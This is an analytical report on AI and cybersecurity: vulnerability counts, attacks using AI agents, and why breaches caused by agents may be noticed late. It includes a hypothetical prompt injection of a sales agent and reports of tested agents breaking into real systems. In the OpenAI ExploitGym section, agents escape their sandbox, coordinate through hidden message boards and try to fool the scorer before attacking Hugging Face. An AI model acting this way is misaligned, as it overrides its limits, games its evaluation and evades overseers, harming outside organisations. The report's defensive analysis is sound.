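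Every patch a maker publishes protects the customers who install it but also gives attackers information about the flaw. When agents help makers fix more flaws, attackers have more patches to study, so discovery by defenders can lead to more attacks on customers who are slow to update.

### How the time to exploitation can be negative

Security companies also measure how quickly attackers use a flaw. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, averages the time between the release of a fix and the first known attack. If attacks begin before the fix is released, as they do with a zero-day, the time for that flaw is negative.

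In one recent case, a suspected Chinese espionage group was exploiting a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage virtual machines, by early September 2026. Broadcom, which makes vCenter, released a fix more than two months later.

Suppose attackers first used one flaw 70 days before its fix, and four others 3, 5, 10 and 12 days after theirs. The average is 8 days before the fix, although the attackers started after the fix in four of the five cases. The median, 5 days after the fix, gives a better idea of the typical case.

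The average also depends on how far back investigators can trace an attack, so better records can make attackers look faster. If investigators had traced the first attack back to only 30 days before the fix, the average in this example would be zero.

Black Kite reports that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before public disclosure. Rapid7 reports an average of three days after disclosure for serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of the exploitation it tracked starting within a week. These figures don't show that attackers slowed down, because the two companies studied different sets of flaws and a few zero-days exploited long before disclosure can move an average from after disclosure to before it.

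A fall in this measure isn't clear evidence of AI use either. The measure can fall because attackers develop n-day attacks more quickly, because zero-days make up a larger share of the flaws they use, or because vendors take longer to fix flaws already under attack.

### Two attacks linked to AI tools

Two publicly documented cases link an attacker's AI tools to a specific zero-day, and the evidence about AI's role is much stronger in one than in the other.

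In May 2026 Google announced that a criminal group had prepared an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case of its kind. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company believes the group developed the attack with AI. Google inferred this, with high confidence, from features of the attack code and did not observe the group using a model.

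The group planned to attack many targets, but mistakes in its code probably hindered the plan. Google told the maker about the flaw, which was then patched. The case is good evidence that criminals use AI to write attacks, but weaker evidence that AI can find zero-days for them, because a person could have found the flaw and used AI only to write the code.

Amazon had more direct evidence in the case it reported in November. On 10 September its investigators found a server that anyone could open, running Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents to test a system's defenses. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the investigators could read the operator's prompts and a history of the agents' actions.

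The operator gave the agents the addresses of computers at universities in East Asia and asked them to gain access. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the agents failed for nearly a full day. They then found a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source program for labeling medical images. They went from mapping the program's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. The operator stepped in for one later session to direct them to a second university.

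Amazon judged with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because there was no fix, advisory, issue report or earlier mention in vulnerability databases, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*. Someone could have told the developers privately, but nothing suggests that anyone did. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA has since added the flaw to its catalog.

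Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets. The operator may have been a spy rather than a criminal. Financially motivated groups also use Cairn, and one cluster of them ran more than 1,100 attack projects with it. OpenAI's test agents also used a zero-day in July, though no attacker was directing them.

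MONAI Label uses AI but isn't agent software, and nobody has suggested that an agent wrote the flawed code. In the Amazon case, agents made an existing flaw dangerous, which supports the prediction that agents will help attackers find zero-days. The case isn't evidence about whether agent software has more zero-days.

### What could explain the totals

Flaws in agent software are too small a part of the register to have caused the rise in disclosures. Google counted 782 disclosures in frameworks for running agents between January and August 2026, about 1.3% of the roughly 61,000 flaws disclosed in that time. All AI-related software accounts for about 2.5%. These flaws could still be numerous for the amount of code involved.

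Agent-written code is harder to rule out because it can be in any product. Even the upper end of the Georgia Tech researchers' estimate for March would be only about 7% of that month's disclosures, though the share may have grown since.

Better searching for old flaws explains more of the increase. Many of the flaws that Mythos found went unnoticed for 10 to 15 years, according to Help Net Security's May forecast. The public CVE records from Anthropic's search include flaws in Linux, FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice, which all existed long before AI agents. As with the OpenSSL flaw from 1998, patching them raises the 2026 total while making old programs safer.

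That benefit is larger if attackers would have found the same flaw. Eric Rescorla's early work suggested that this might be rare. But Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, wrote in 2026 that other researchers had independently found several flaws after AI tools found them. The developers responded by releasing fixes more often. If researchers with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably will too. That would make patching more valuable and the 4,458 unpatched flaws on Anthropic's list more dangerous.

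Changes in record-keeping also affect the totals. Cisco now groups several flaws under one CVE number, which lowers the count. A few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of the year's disclosures, so one company's decision to publish more can change a month's figures. Since 15 April, the US National Vulnerability Database has prioritized adding details for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that matters to the government. It still lists the others, but with less information, which will make it harder to work out later what kinds of flaws caused the surge.

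A more serious problem is that exploited zero-days are counted only when someone catches the attack. Suppose attackers used 20 zero-days a month in both 2025 and 2026. If defenders caught 40% of them in the first year and 55% in the second, the count would rise from 8 a month to 11. A real increase could also go unrecorded if attackers got better at hiding. Charrier and colleagues suspect this has happened with browsers, where recorded zero-day attacks have fallen to historic lows, though they also credit better browser security. They think attacks on routers and security appliances are undercounted too, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intruders.

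Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted by ITPro, offers two explanations for the small rise in exploited zero-days. Either AI isn't yet good enough to find important zero-days on a large scale, or attackers are finding many and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are searching with the same kind of tools. The first is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's 271 flaws and the thousands that outside firms have confirmed for Anthropic. Google's explanation seems more plausible: turning a published fix into an attack often takes less work than finding a new flaw.

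Two trends that were under way before Mythos appeared could have raised the 2026 count without AI. In 2025, for the first time in its records, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. Attackers were also moving toward business software, which accounted for 48% of zero-days that year, its highest share so far.

The Amazon case also shows how late a zero-day can enter the count. At the end of September, Google had not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. The attack on MONAI Label, which was at least similar to one, had happened about three weeks earlier but became public only in November. Amazon learned of it because the operator left a server open without a password. Otherwise, the attack might still be missing from the 2026 figures.

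## Reasons why a breach caused by an agent may be noticed late

A company's own agent already has access to its systems, so nobody is surprised to see it at work there, whereas an attacker's agent has to break in first. This is the main reason to expect breaches caused by the company's agent to go unnoticed for longer. How long depends partly on what counts as noticing, because a breach can be recorded months before anyone understands it.

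### Five moments in a breach

Suppose a sales employee uses an agent that reads email, looks up customer records and answers routine questions. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent starts including customers' details in its replies.

| Moment | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | The agent sends the stranger a first batch of customer records | 1 March |
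| First recorded signal | The mail server logs the message | 1 March |
| Recognition | A customer reports a scam call, and the security team concludes that data has leaked | 10 May |
| Attribution | The team establishes that the agent sent the records, and whose agent it was | 20 May |
| Notice | The company writes to the affected customers | 19 June |

The detection lag is the 70 days between the harmful act and its recognition. The mail server's log existed from the first day, but it didn't shorten the lag because nobody saw anything wrong in it.

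Any one of these intervals can be long even if the others are short. A signal may come late, or never, if nothing records what the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an agent's tools may operate outside what its owner monitors. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install security updates and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs.

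Signs of a breach can also exist for months before anyone recognizes them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but recognized the breaches only in late July. Staff may also investigate an alert without recognizing the problem. OpenAI staff investigated one on 27 June, before the Hugging Face breach, and allowed the test run to continue.

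A company can recognize a breach before it knows which model caused it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the July attack in some detail when the company still didn't know which model was behind it. Anthropic learned both things at nearly the same time, because it found the breaches in its own models' transcripts.

Organizations can take longer to report a breach than to detect it. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, studied 2,123 breach notices filed in California and found a median of 20 days from breach to identification, then another 44 days until notice. Counting the days until the public announcement would therefore overstate how long a typical breach went undetected.

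### A trusted account without a fixed routine

The sales agent in this example uses a valid password or access key, and the stranger never needs to log in. Security tools that look for stolen passwords, unfamiliar devices or malicious programs therefore have nothing to detect. A dishonest employee can avoid detection in the same way, but the stranger only had to send an email, without recruiting anyone or stealing a password.

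A company can still look for unusual behavior, but that requires knowing what is usual. The agencies point out that an agent can respond differently to identical prompts, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding information changes. Its workload may also vary more than a person's. Suppose an employee opens an average of 40 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and an alarm goes off at three standard deviations above the average, or 70 records. If an agent averages 200 a day with a standard deviation of 100, its alarm goes off at 500. A leak that involves opening 100 extra records on an average day would set off the employee's alarm but not the agent's.

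This problem is worst for agents with broad jobs. An agent that only books meeting rooms may be more predictable than a person. Instead of totals, the company could watch for particular actions, such as sending customer records to an address no customer has used before.

An agent's actions may also look like its user's. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log requests an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own. This mainly delays attribution, but it can also delay recognition of the breach if an analyst closes an alert because it shows a familiar employee's name and a plausible action.

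Many companies have set up their agents in a way that causes this confusion. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit. In the survey, 43% of organizations said that their agents used shared accounts, 36% that agents had their own identities, and 31% that agents operated under a human user's identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Only 32% said they could "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sponsored the survey, sells software for managing agents' identities.

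However, 69% of respondents to the same survey agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it, though only 25% "strongly" agreed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites another Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. This second test is stricter, and a company that can trace most of its agents but not all would fail it. Many companies can probably trace some agents well and others badly.

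### Small steps and scattered records

The harm an agent causes can be spread over many steps that it is allowed to take. Suppose the company's mail filter flags any message containing more than 50 customer records. If the agent emails out 10 records a day, it will have sent 700 by the time the customer complains on 10 May, without any message coming near the limit. Checking whether each action is allowed would not catch this either, because reading customer records and answering email are both part of the agent's job.

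A human thief can also steal slowly, but has to return each day and risk being seen. An agent could repeat the leak without further direction, for example if the stranger's instructions were saved in its memory. Each repetition also gives the company another chance to notice. If each day's leak had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of finding it within 70 days would be about 50%. But the chances aren't independent if a filter misses the same kind of message every time, so the real figure could be much lower.

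The records needed to spot the pattern may be split among several companies. One provider logs the email, another logs the database searches, and the company that hosts the model stores its inputs and outputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes three difficulties in combining these records. Investigators have to match events recorded in different formats, the original request has to stay attached as one agent passes work to another, and every log has to be kept until someone needs it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one agent hands a task to a second, which then retrieves sensitive data. The log names the second agent but not the one that started the task.

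*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) explains that a victim can see what an agent did but not the account behind it, while the model's provider can see the account but not what the agent did elsewhere, so neither can connect the two alone. The paper acknowledges that human attackers are just as hard to trace and that investigators can already solve individual cases, but it warns that agents may cause more cases than investigators can handle one at a time. Like the World Economic Forum's warning, this mostly concerns attribution. It bears on detection only where investigators need the combined records to see that a breach happened.

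Sometimes the records are complete and in one place, but nobody is assigned to read them. In Baron's survey, security teams were mainly responsible for agents' identities and access in 28% of organizations, developers in 21% and IT departments in 19%, while 9% had no clear owner. These figures don't cover who reads the logs, but a company that hasn't decided who controls an agent may not have decided who watches it either. The logs are also tedious to read because they are long and full of repeated text.

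Organizations had these problems long before agents. In the Hugging Face attack, according to the security training company SANS, the alerts had too low a severity rating and came over a weekend, so nobody on call received a page. The same mistake would have delayed the response to a human intruder, but an agent can do more damage during the delay.

### Speed and lag

In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of Trend Micro argues that detection methods built around attackers who take hours or days won't work against an agent that takes minutes. His point is about the speed of the attack, which is different from how long a breach goes unnoticed, because a company can notice a fast breach almost at once and still be too late to stop it.

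The amount the sales agent leaks is the rate of the leak multiplied by how long it lasts. The leak ends when the company intervenes or no records are left. At 10 records a day, the company would lose 700 records over a lag of 70 days. If the agent instead sent 1,000 records a minute from a database of 12,000, it would finish in 12 minutes. An alert after 15 minutes would be very fast by the usual standards, but the company would already have lost every record.

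Average detection times could therefore fall while losses rose. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

SANS estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people, so eight hours of a person's work would take them about ten minutes. But agents can also take longer, as at Hugging Face, where SANS counts four days from the first probing to the full attack. For most of that time, the activity blended in with the company's own automated processes.

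An alert also has to reach someone who can stop the agent. In Baron's survey, 29% of organizations were very confident that they could quickly cut off an agent that misbehaved, and another 35% were moderately confident.

### Noisy agents and fuller records

There are also good reasons to expect agents' breaches to be noticed sooner. One is that agents' activity can set off security alarms. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of alarms that coding agents set off on customers' Windows computers in June. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a built-in Windows tool, and the security software blocked the command several times over ten minutes. Codex then tried a second built-in tool, which the software also blocked. Attackers often use both tools to download malicious programs.

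The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists other signs that can give an agent away, including repeated actions, many actions at once, and log entries that contain things the model made up. SANS adds that an agent that tries everything it finds is likely to use a decoy password that a careful person would avoid. Hugging Face had no decoy passwords, so the attack didn't test this claim.

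Alarms are less useful for finding attacks if harmless agents also set them off. Suppose a company gets 10 serious alarms a week and 2 of them are real attacks. If agents add 90 harmless alarms, the share of real attacks falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, and analysts will probably check each alarm less carefully. Sophos has already adjusted one detection rule, written more than five years ago to catch disguised commands, because agents write similar commands for ordinary reasons.

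The noise also comes mostly from agents trying to do things they can't or shouldn't do, so a company is more likely to catch an agent that has gone beyond its task and is exploring unfamiliar systems. The sales agent doesn't need to guess a password or try a blocked command, because it can already read the records and send the email.

Agents usually leave fuller records than people. A transcript can include every command and some of the model's reasoning, whereas employees rarely write down their reasons. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the model's reasoning in the transcripts identified its target as a real company. Full records also make investigation faster. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. The company first had to switch to a model running on its own machines, because the safeguards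 on commercial models blocked requests containing real attack commands.

Anthropic's review is the best evidence both that breaches caused by agents can be found quickly and that they can be noticed late. The company found suspicious transcripts on the day it started searching 141,006 test runs, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The delay of up to three months came from not searching the transcripts sooner, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly. The two affected organizations that it managed to reach hadn't noticed the breaches.

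### How many breaches nobody has found yet

If detection is slow and breaches are becoming more common, many breaches will be too recent for anyone to have found. The size of this effect depends on the daily growth rate of breaches, *g*, and the chance that an undetected breach is found on any given day, *h*. If *h* is constant, detection times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*h* days.

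Suppose *B* new breaches are happening each day. If growth has been steady for a long time, the total number so far, *N*, also grows at rate *g*. It increases by *B* a day, so *gN* = *B* and *N* = *B*/*g*. The number still undetected, *U*, grows at the same rate, but discoveries remove *hU* a day:

*gU* = *B* − *hU*, so *U* = *B*/(*g* + *h*).

The undetected share is *U*/*N* = *g*/(*g* + *h*), and the share already found is

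*h*/(*g* + *h*).

If breaches double every six months, their growth rate *g* is about 0.0038 a day. If detection takes 200 days on average, the detection rate *h* is 0.005 a day, and the share found is 0.005/0.0088, or about 57%. If detection takes 20 days on average, the share is about 93%. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count deaths early in an outbreak, because some patients who will die are still alive. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* derives an equivalent formula for that case.

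| Average detection time | Share found if breaches double every 6 months | Share found if they double every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 93% | 96% |
| 100 days | 72% | 84% |
| 200 days | 57% | 72% |
| 400 days | 40% | 57% |

The growth rates in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured how fast agent-caused breaches are increasing. The table does show how comparing the numbers of known breaches could mislead. Suppose investigators know of 100 breaches caused by agents and 100 of another kind, and both kinds are doubling every six months. If the average detection time is 200 days for breaches caused by agents and 20 days for the other kind, the true totals are about 176 and 108.

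Leaving out breaches that haven't been found yet also makes early estimates of detection time too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* warns that this bias is largest while an epidemic is growing. In this model, the average detection time among breaches already found is 1/(*g* + *h*), so a true average of 200 days would appear as 114 days.

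Early counts of ordinary breaches can miss most of them. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) used a US database of publicly reported breaches. Of those that occurred in January 2022, 5 had been reported by the end of that month and 91 by the end of the year. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that US breaches seemed to become less frequent after 2020, but that their frequency rose when an estimate of unreported breaches was included. Both studies measure the delay until a public report, which is longer than the detection lag.

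Assuming that a breach has the same chance of being found each day probably overstates the number of hidden breaches. In Xu and Nguyen's California data, the average time to identification was 102 days but the median was 20, because a few breaches took years to find. With a constant daily chance, the same average would give a median of about 71 days. If four-fifths of breaches took 20 days to find on average and the rest took 920, the overall average would still be 200 days, but about 79% would have been found, not 57%. Most of those still hidden would be the hard-to-find kind. On the other hand, the model assumes that every breach is eventually found, which is surely too optimistic.

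None of this makes a lack of known breaches evidence of hidden ones. The formula scales up the number already found, so if that number is zero, so is the estimate. Finding no breaches can even be evidence that there were few. If a company has a 57% chance of having found any given past breach, it could easily have missed one, but the chance of missing all of four would be only about 3%. That assumes the chances of finding each breach are independent, which they aren't if the breaches exploit the same blind spot. If a company never checks what its agents have done, *h* is close to zero, and finding no breaches is almost no evidence that none occurred.

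## Breach surveys and usual detection times

Whether organizations notice agents' breaches late depends on how long they usually take to notice a breach. Two widely used figures come from annual reports by Mandiant, which gives a median of 14 days, and IBM, which gives a mean of 183 days. The invented sales agent's leak, which went unnoticed for 70 days, would count as detected late by Mandiant's figure but early by IBM's.

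### Mandiant's 14 days

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is based on the targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025. The overall median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The 2025 figures depended heavily on who the intruder was and, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), on who noticed the intruder.

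| Cases in 2025 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| All investigations | 14 days |
| The organization detected the intrusion itself | about 9 days |
| Someone outside told the organization | 25 days |
| Espionage groups | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days |

Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%. Attackers notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, since victims have to know about an attack before they will pay a ransom. Nobody sends a ransom demand when an agent leaks records by mistake, so the overall median includes some quick detections of a kind that wouldn't happen with agents' accidents.

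North Korean IT workers get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They are probably the closest human parallel in Mandiant's data to a company's own agent, because the company gives them their accounts and expects to see them at work. If breaches caused by agents had a median detection time of 60 days, that would be slow compared with the overall median but about half the median for these workers. The parallel isn't exact, because the workers hide on purpose and a misled agent usually doesn't.

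Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to these workers and to espionage. The median rose even though organizations detected a larger share of intrusions themselves than in 2024, when they detected 43%. Companies were also adopting agents during this time, but that doesn't show that agents slowed detection. Mandiant does not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025.

### Why IBM's figure is so much longer

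IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, base their figures on interviews about breaches at 602 organizations. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. IBM (2025) defines the total, here 247 days, as running until the organization has contained the breach and restored its services, so only the 183 days can be compared with dwell time.

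Part of the gap between 14 and 183 days arises because the first figure is a median and the second is a mean. The same set of breaches could produce both. For example, if ten breaches took 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 16, 40, 120, 400 and 1,221 days to detect, the median would be 14 days and the mean 183. Real detection times are probably less skewed. In the California notices that Xu and Nguyen studied, the mean was about five times the median. At that ratio, Mandiant's median would correspond to a mean of about 71 days, still far below 183.

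The two companies also study different cases. Mandiant's figures cover targeted attacks. In IBM's sample, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*, malicious attacks caused only 55% of breaches, human error 23% and IT failure 22%. If an employee leaves a database open to the internet, there may be no intruder to set off an alarm, and the database can stay exposed for months. A badly configured agent could cause the same kind of breach. The best baseline for such a breach would be the detection time for human error and IT failure alone.

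Mandiant's investigators also date an intrusion from different evidence than IBM does, using logs and other traces where IBM relies on interviews. Either method can get the start date wrong. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that attackers using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. If the earliest logs are gone, investigators may date the start too late and record too short a dwell time. The same could happen if an agent's earliest transcripts are gone.

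IBM's average time to identify and contain a breach rose from 241 days to 247 in 2026. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), suggests that the likely reason is the growing complexity of attacks, including AI-driven ones. But the rise may be due to chance. If the standard deviation of individual breach times is about as large as their average, the mean of 602 breaches has a standard error of about 10 days. The difference between two years with samples of that size then has a standard error of about 14 days, more than twice the six-day rise.

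### Where agents fit in the breach reports

These summaries from Mandiant and IBM don't give detection times for breaches caused by an organization's own AI agents, so they can't show whether such breaches take longer to notice than others.

Mandiant mostly discusses AI as something attackers use. In one case that comes closer to a hijacked agent, a malicious program called QUIETVAULT looked for AI tools installed on the victim's machine and prompted them to find files containing access tokens. However, the program had to be on the machine first, so the AI tools did not cause the original breach.

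IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes two kinds of breach that involve AI. In the first, attackers use AI, most often to impersonate someone with a deepfake. In the second, they attack an AI model or application. About one in five organizations reported the second kind, which would include a prompt injection against an agent, but also one against a chatbot with no tools, or an attempt to extract a model's training data. If an agent disclosed records with no attacker involved, the breach would fit neither description, and an interviewer might reasonably record it as an IT failure or a human error.

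IBM gives costs for some of these attacks, but they aren't a reliable guide to detection times because cost also depends on the industry and the data involved. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Prompt injection cost $5.89 million, which might reflect slow detection, but the average for all healthcare breaches was even higher, at $6.64 million.

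Verizon's annual report has a much larger sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to jcmunera.pages.dev's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). The AI findings that Verizon highlights in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) concern employees using unapproved AI tools and web traffic from AI bots, not breaches caused by agents. If even 1% of the breaches came from victims' own agents, there would be about 220 to compare with the rest, which could be enough for a useful comparison if investigators had recorded the cause and both dates.

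Even with a separate category for breaches caused by agents, these editions would probably have contained few cases because they cover too early a period. Mandiant's cases end in December 2025 and IBM's in February 2026, a month after OpenClaw's relaunch. If one of IBM's organizations identified a breach on the last day of that period, after the average 183 days, the breach had begun in late August 2025, before OpenClaw existed.

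Public databases of AI incidents cover newer cases, but their dates don't measure detection time. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, gives a date for each incident and for each article about it. The gap between the incident and the first article is the time the incident took to reach the press. If a newspaper had reported the sales agent's leak on 20 June, the day after the company wrote to its customers, the gap would be 111 days, although the company had recognized the breach after 70. To measure detection lag, a database would need to record the date of discovery separately, and many companies never publish that date.

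### One in eight AI breaches

One widely repeated figure concerns agents directly. In March 2026 HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security products for AI, announced that one in eight reported AI breaches was "linked to agentic systems". The figure came from a survey of 250 IT and security leaders. Claw Times (2026) then wrote that agents "account for" more than one in eight, which is a stronger claim, because a breach can be linked to an agent without the agent having caused it.

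The term "AI breach" is just as broad. Depending on the question's wording, respondents might have counted a stolen model, a chatbot that revealed private data, or an employee who pasted customer records into an unapproved tool. The sample size is also uncertain, because the web page for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers to research from more than 500 security professionals.

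If the survey had 250 respondents, the one-in-eight figure is based on very few cases. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI threat landscape report shows agentic systems widening AI risk* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents didn't know whether they had had an AI breach in the past year, which leaves about 172 who could have reported one. If all of them had, and each described a single breach, one in eight would be about 22 breaches. With sampling error alone, the true share could then be anywhere from about 8% to 18%. Some of the 172 presumably answered no, so the number of cases was probably lower and the range wider.

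Even a precise share of breaches would not show that agents are riskier than other AI systems. If agents made up one in eight of the respondents' AI systems and were as safe as the rest, they would cause one in eight breaches. HiddenLayer describes companies as still in the early stages of deploying agents, so agents may well make up a smaller share of systems, in which case the figure would suggest that they are riskier. The figure doesn't measure detection time, so it can't support the claim about late detection.

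The share who didn't know, 31%, is more relevant to detection but also hard to interpret. Some of these people may work at companies with poor monitoring, while others may not have heard about a breach their colleagues found.

### How well companies think they can see their agents

Like the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Baron reported, other surveys cover companies' controls. IBM asked about "non-human identities", the accounts and access keys that software uses, including agents. Baker Donelson reports that 46% of organizations secured these identities in their AI workflows. Of that group, 55% managed machine identities from creation to removal, which requires at least a partial inventory, and 36% monitored the identities' behavior.

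These figures come to only about 25% and 17% of all the organizations in the study. They cover more than agents, and every organization in the study had suffered a breach, so companies in general may be better prepared. IBM sells security software, so, like HiddenLayer, it has a commercial interest in reporting this gap.

Answers about readiness vary even more. According to Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), 82% of executives in one survey were confident that their policies protected against unauthorized actions by agents. In a Cisco survey that Claw Times cites, only 29% of companies felt prepared to secure agents. The security company Darktrace found in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 92% of its respondents were concerned about agents' effect on security. These results needn't conflict, because a person can be confident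 in a policy while being unprepared for a serious attack and concerned about agents.

The 88% in Intelligibberish's title is the share of organizations that had a confirmed or suspected security incident involving agents in the past year. In IBM's study, attacks on any kind of AI system made up only 21% of breaches. Most of this difference could come from what each survey counted. A suspected incident might be a strange log entry or a blocked attempt, while IBM's study counted only breaches.

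Surveys like these can show how ready companies believe they are. A security chief can also say fairly reliably whether the company stores its agents' logs and whether anyone is assigned to read them. But nobody can report a breach they haven't noticed, so weak monitoring can look good. Suppose two companies each have ten breaches. One finds all ten, after an average of 40 days. The other finds only the two most obvious ones, after 5 days each. In a survey, the second company would appear to have fewer breaches and to detect them eight times as fast.

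A staged breach avoids this problem because the tester knows when it began. Mandiant recommends that companies stage realistic attacks and measure how long their security teams take to detect them. A company could do the same with its own agent by having it send fake customer records to an outside address and counting the days until someone noticed. Repeating the test with an employee's account would let the company compare detection times for the two. The company could also count the breaches that staff never found.

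## Incidents in which agents broke into real systems

Incident reports can fill some of the gap left by the breach surveys. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough dates to work out how long the break-ins went unnoticed.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program using a particular flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents installed software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and can connect to the internet to fetch new ones.

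OpenAI's tests include 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. Agents that got stuck often looked for another way to pass. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May, and the notes grew into a shared message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both the message board and the internet access at about that time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

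On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open connections on the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

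The agents used their administrator access for another week. Their activity became so heavy that Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July, which led to a new alert and a second investigation on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorized account and settings that had been changed, and realized that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, removed the password that the agents had shared, and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Tests resumed on 7 July.

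The repairs addressed the flaw but not the agents' behavior. The incident response leaders didn't yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert had come across it. Some of the agents in the new tests had trained during the weeks the old board existed, and they soon built another by writing messages in folder names.

### The attack on Hugging Face

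Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research later worked at OpenAI's offices to study what the agents did next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

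OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face was an obvious place to look for solutions or information about the scorer because it hosts models and data for tests like this one.

On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left accessible without a login, and used it as a base. The next day they found access keys belonging to 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset they had uploaded made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal passwords and other internal settings. By that afternoon they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several groups of servers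 in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face later recovered records of 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. About 66% of them took place on the weekend of 11 and 12 July, calculated from the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The last action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off the agents' network access.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security signals and credits that system with exposing the attack by connecting several signals. Outside summaries disagree about why the attack wasn't exposed sooner. According to noze, several tools raised signals during the attack but nothing combined them. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says that the system did connect the signals but failed to get anyone's attention. Hugging Face's own account fits Kaspersky's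 version better. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

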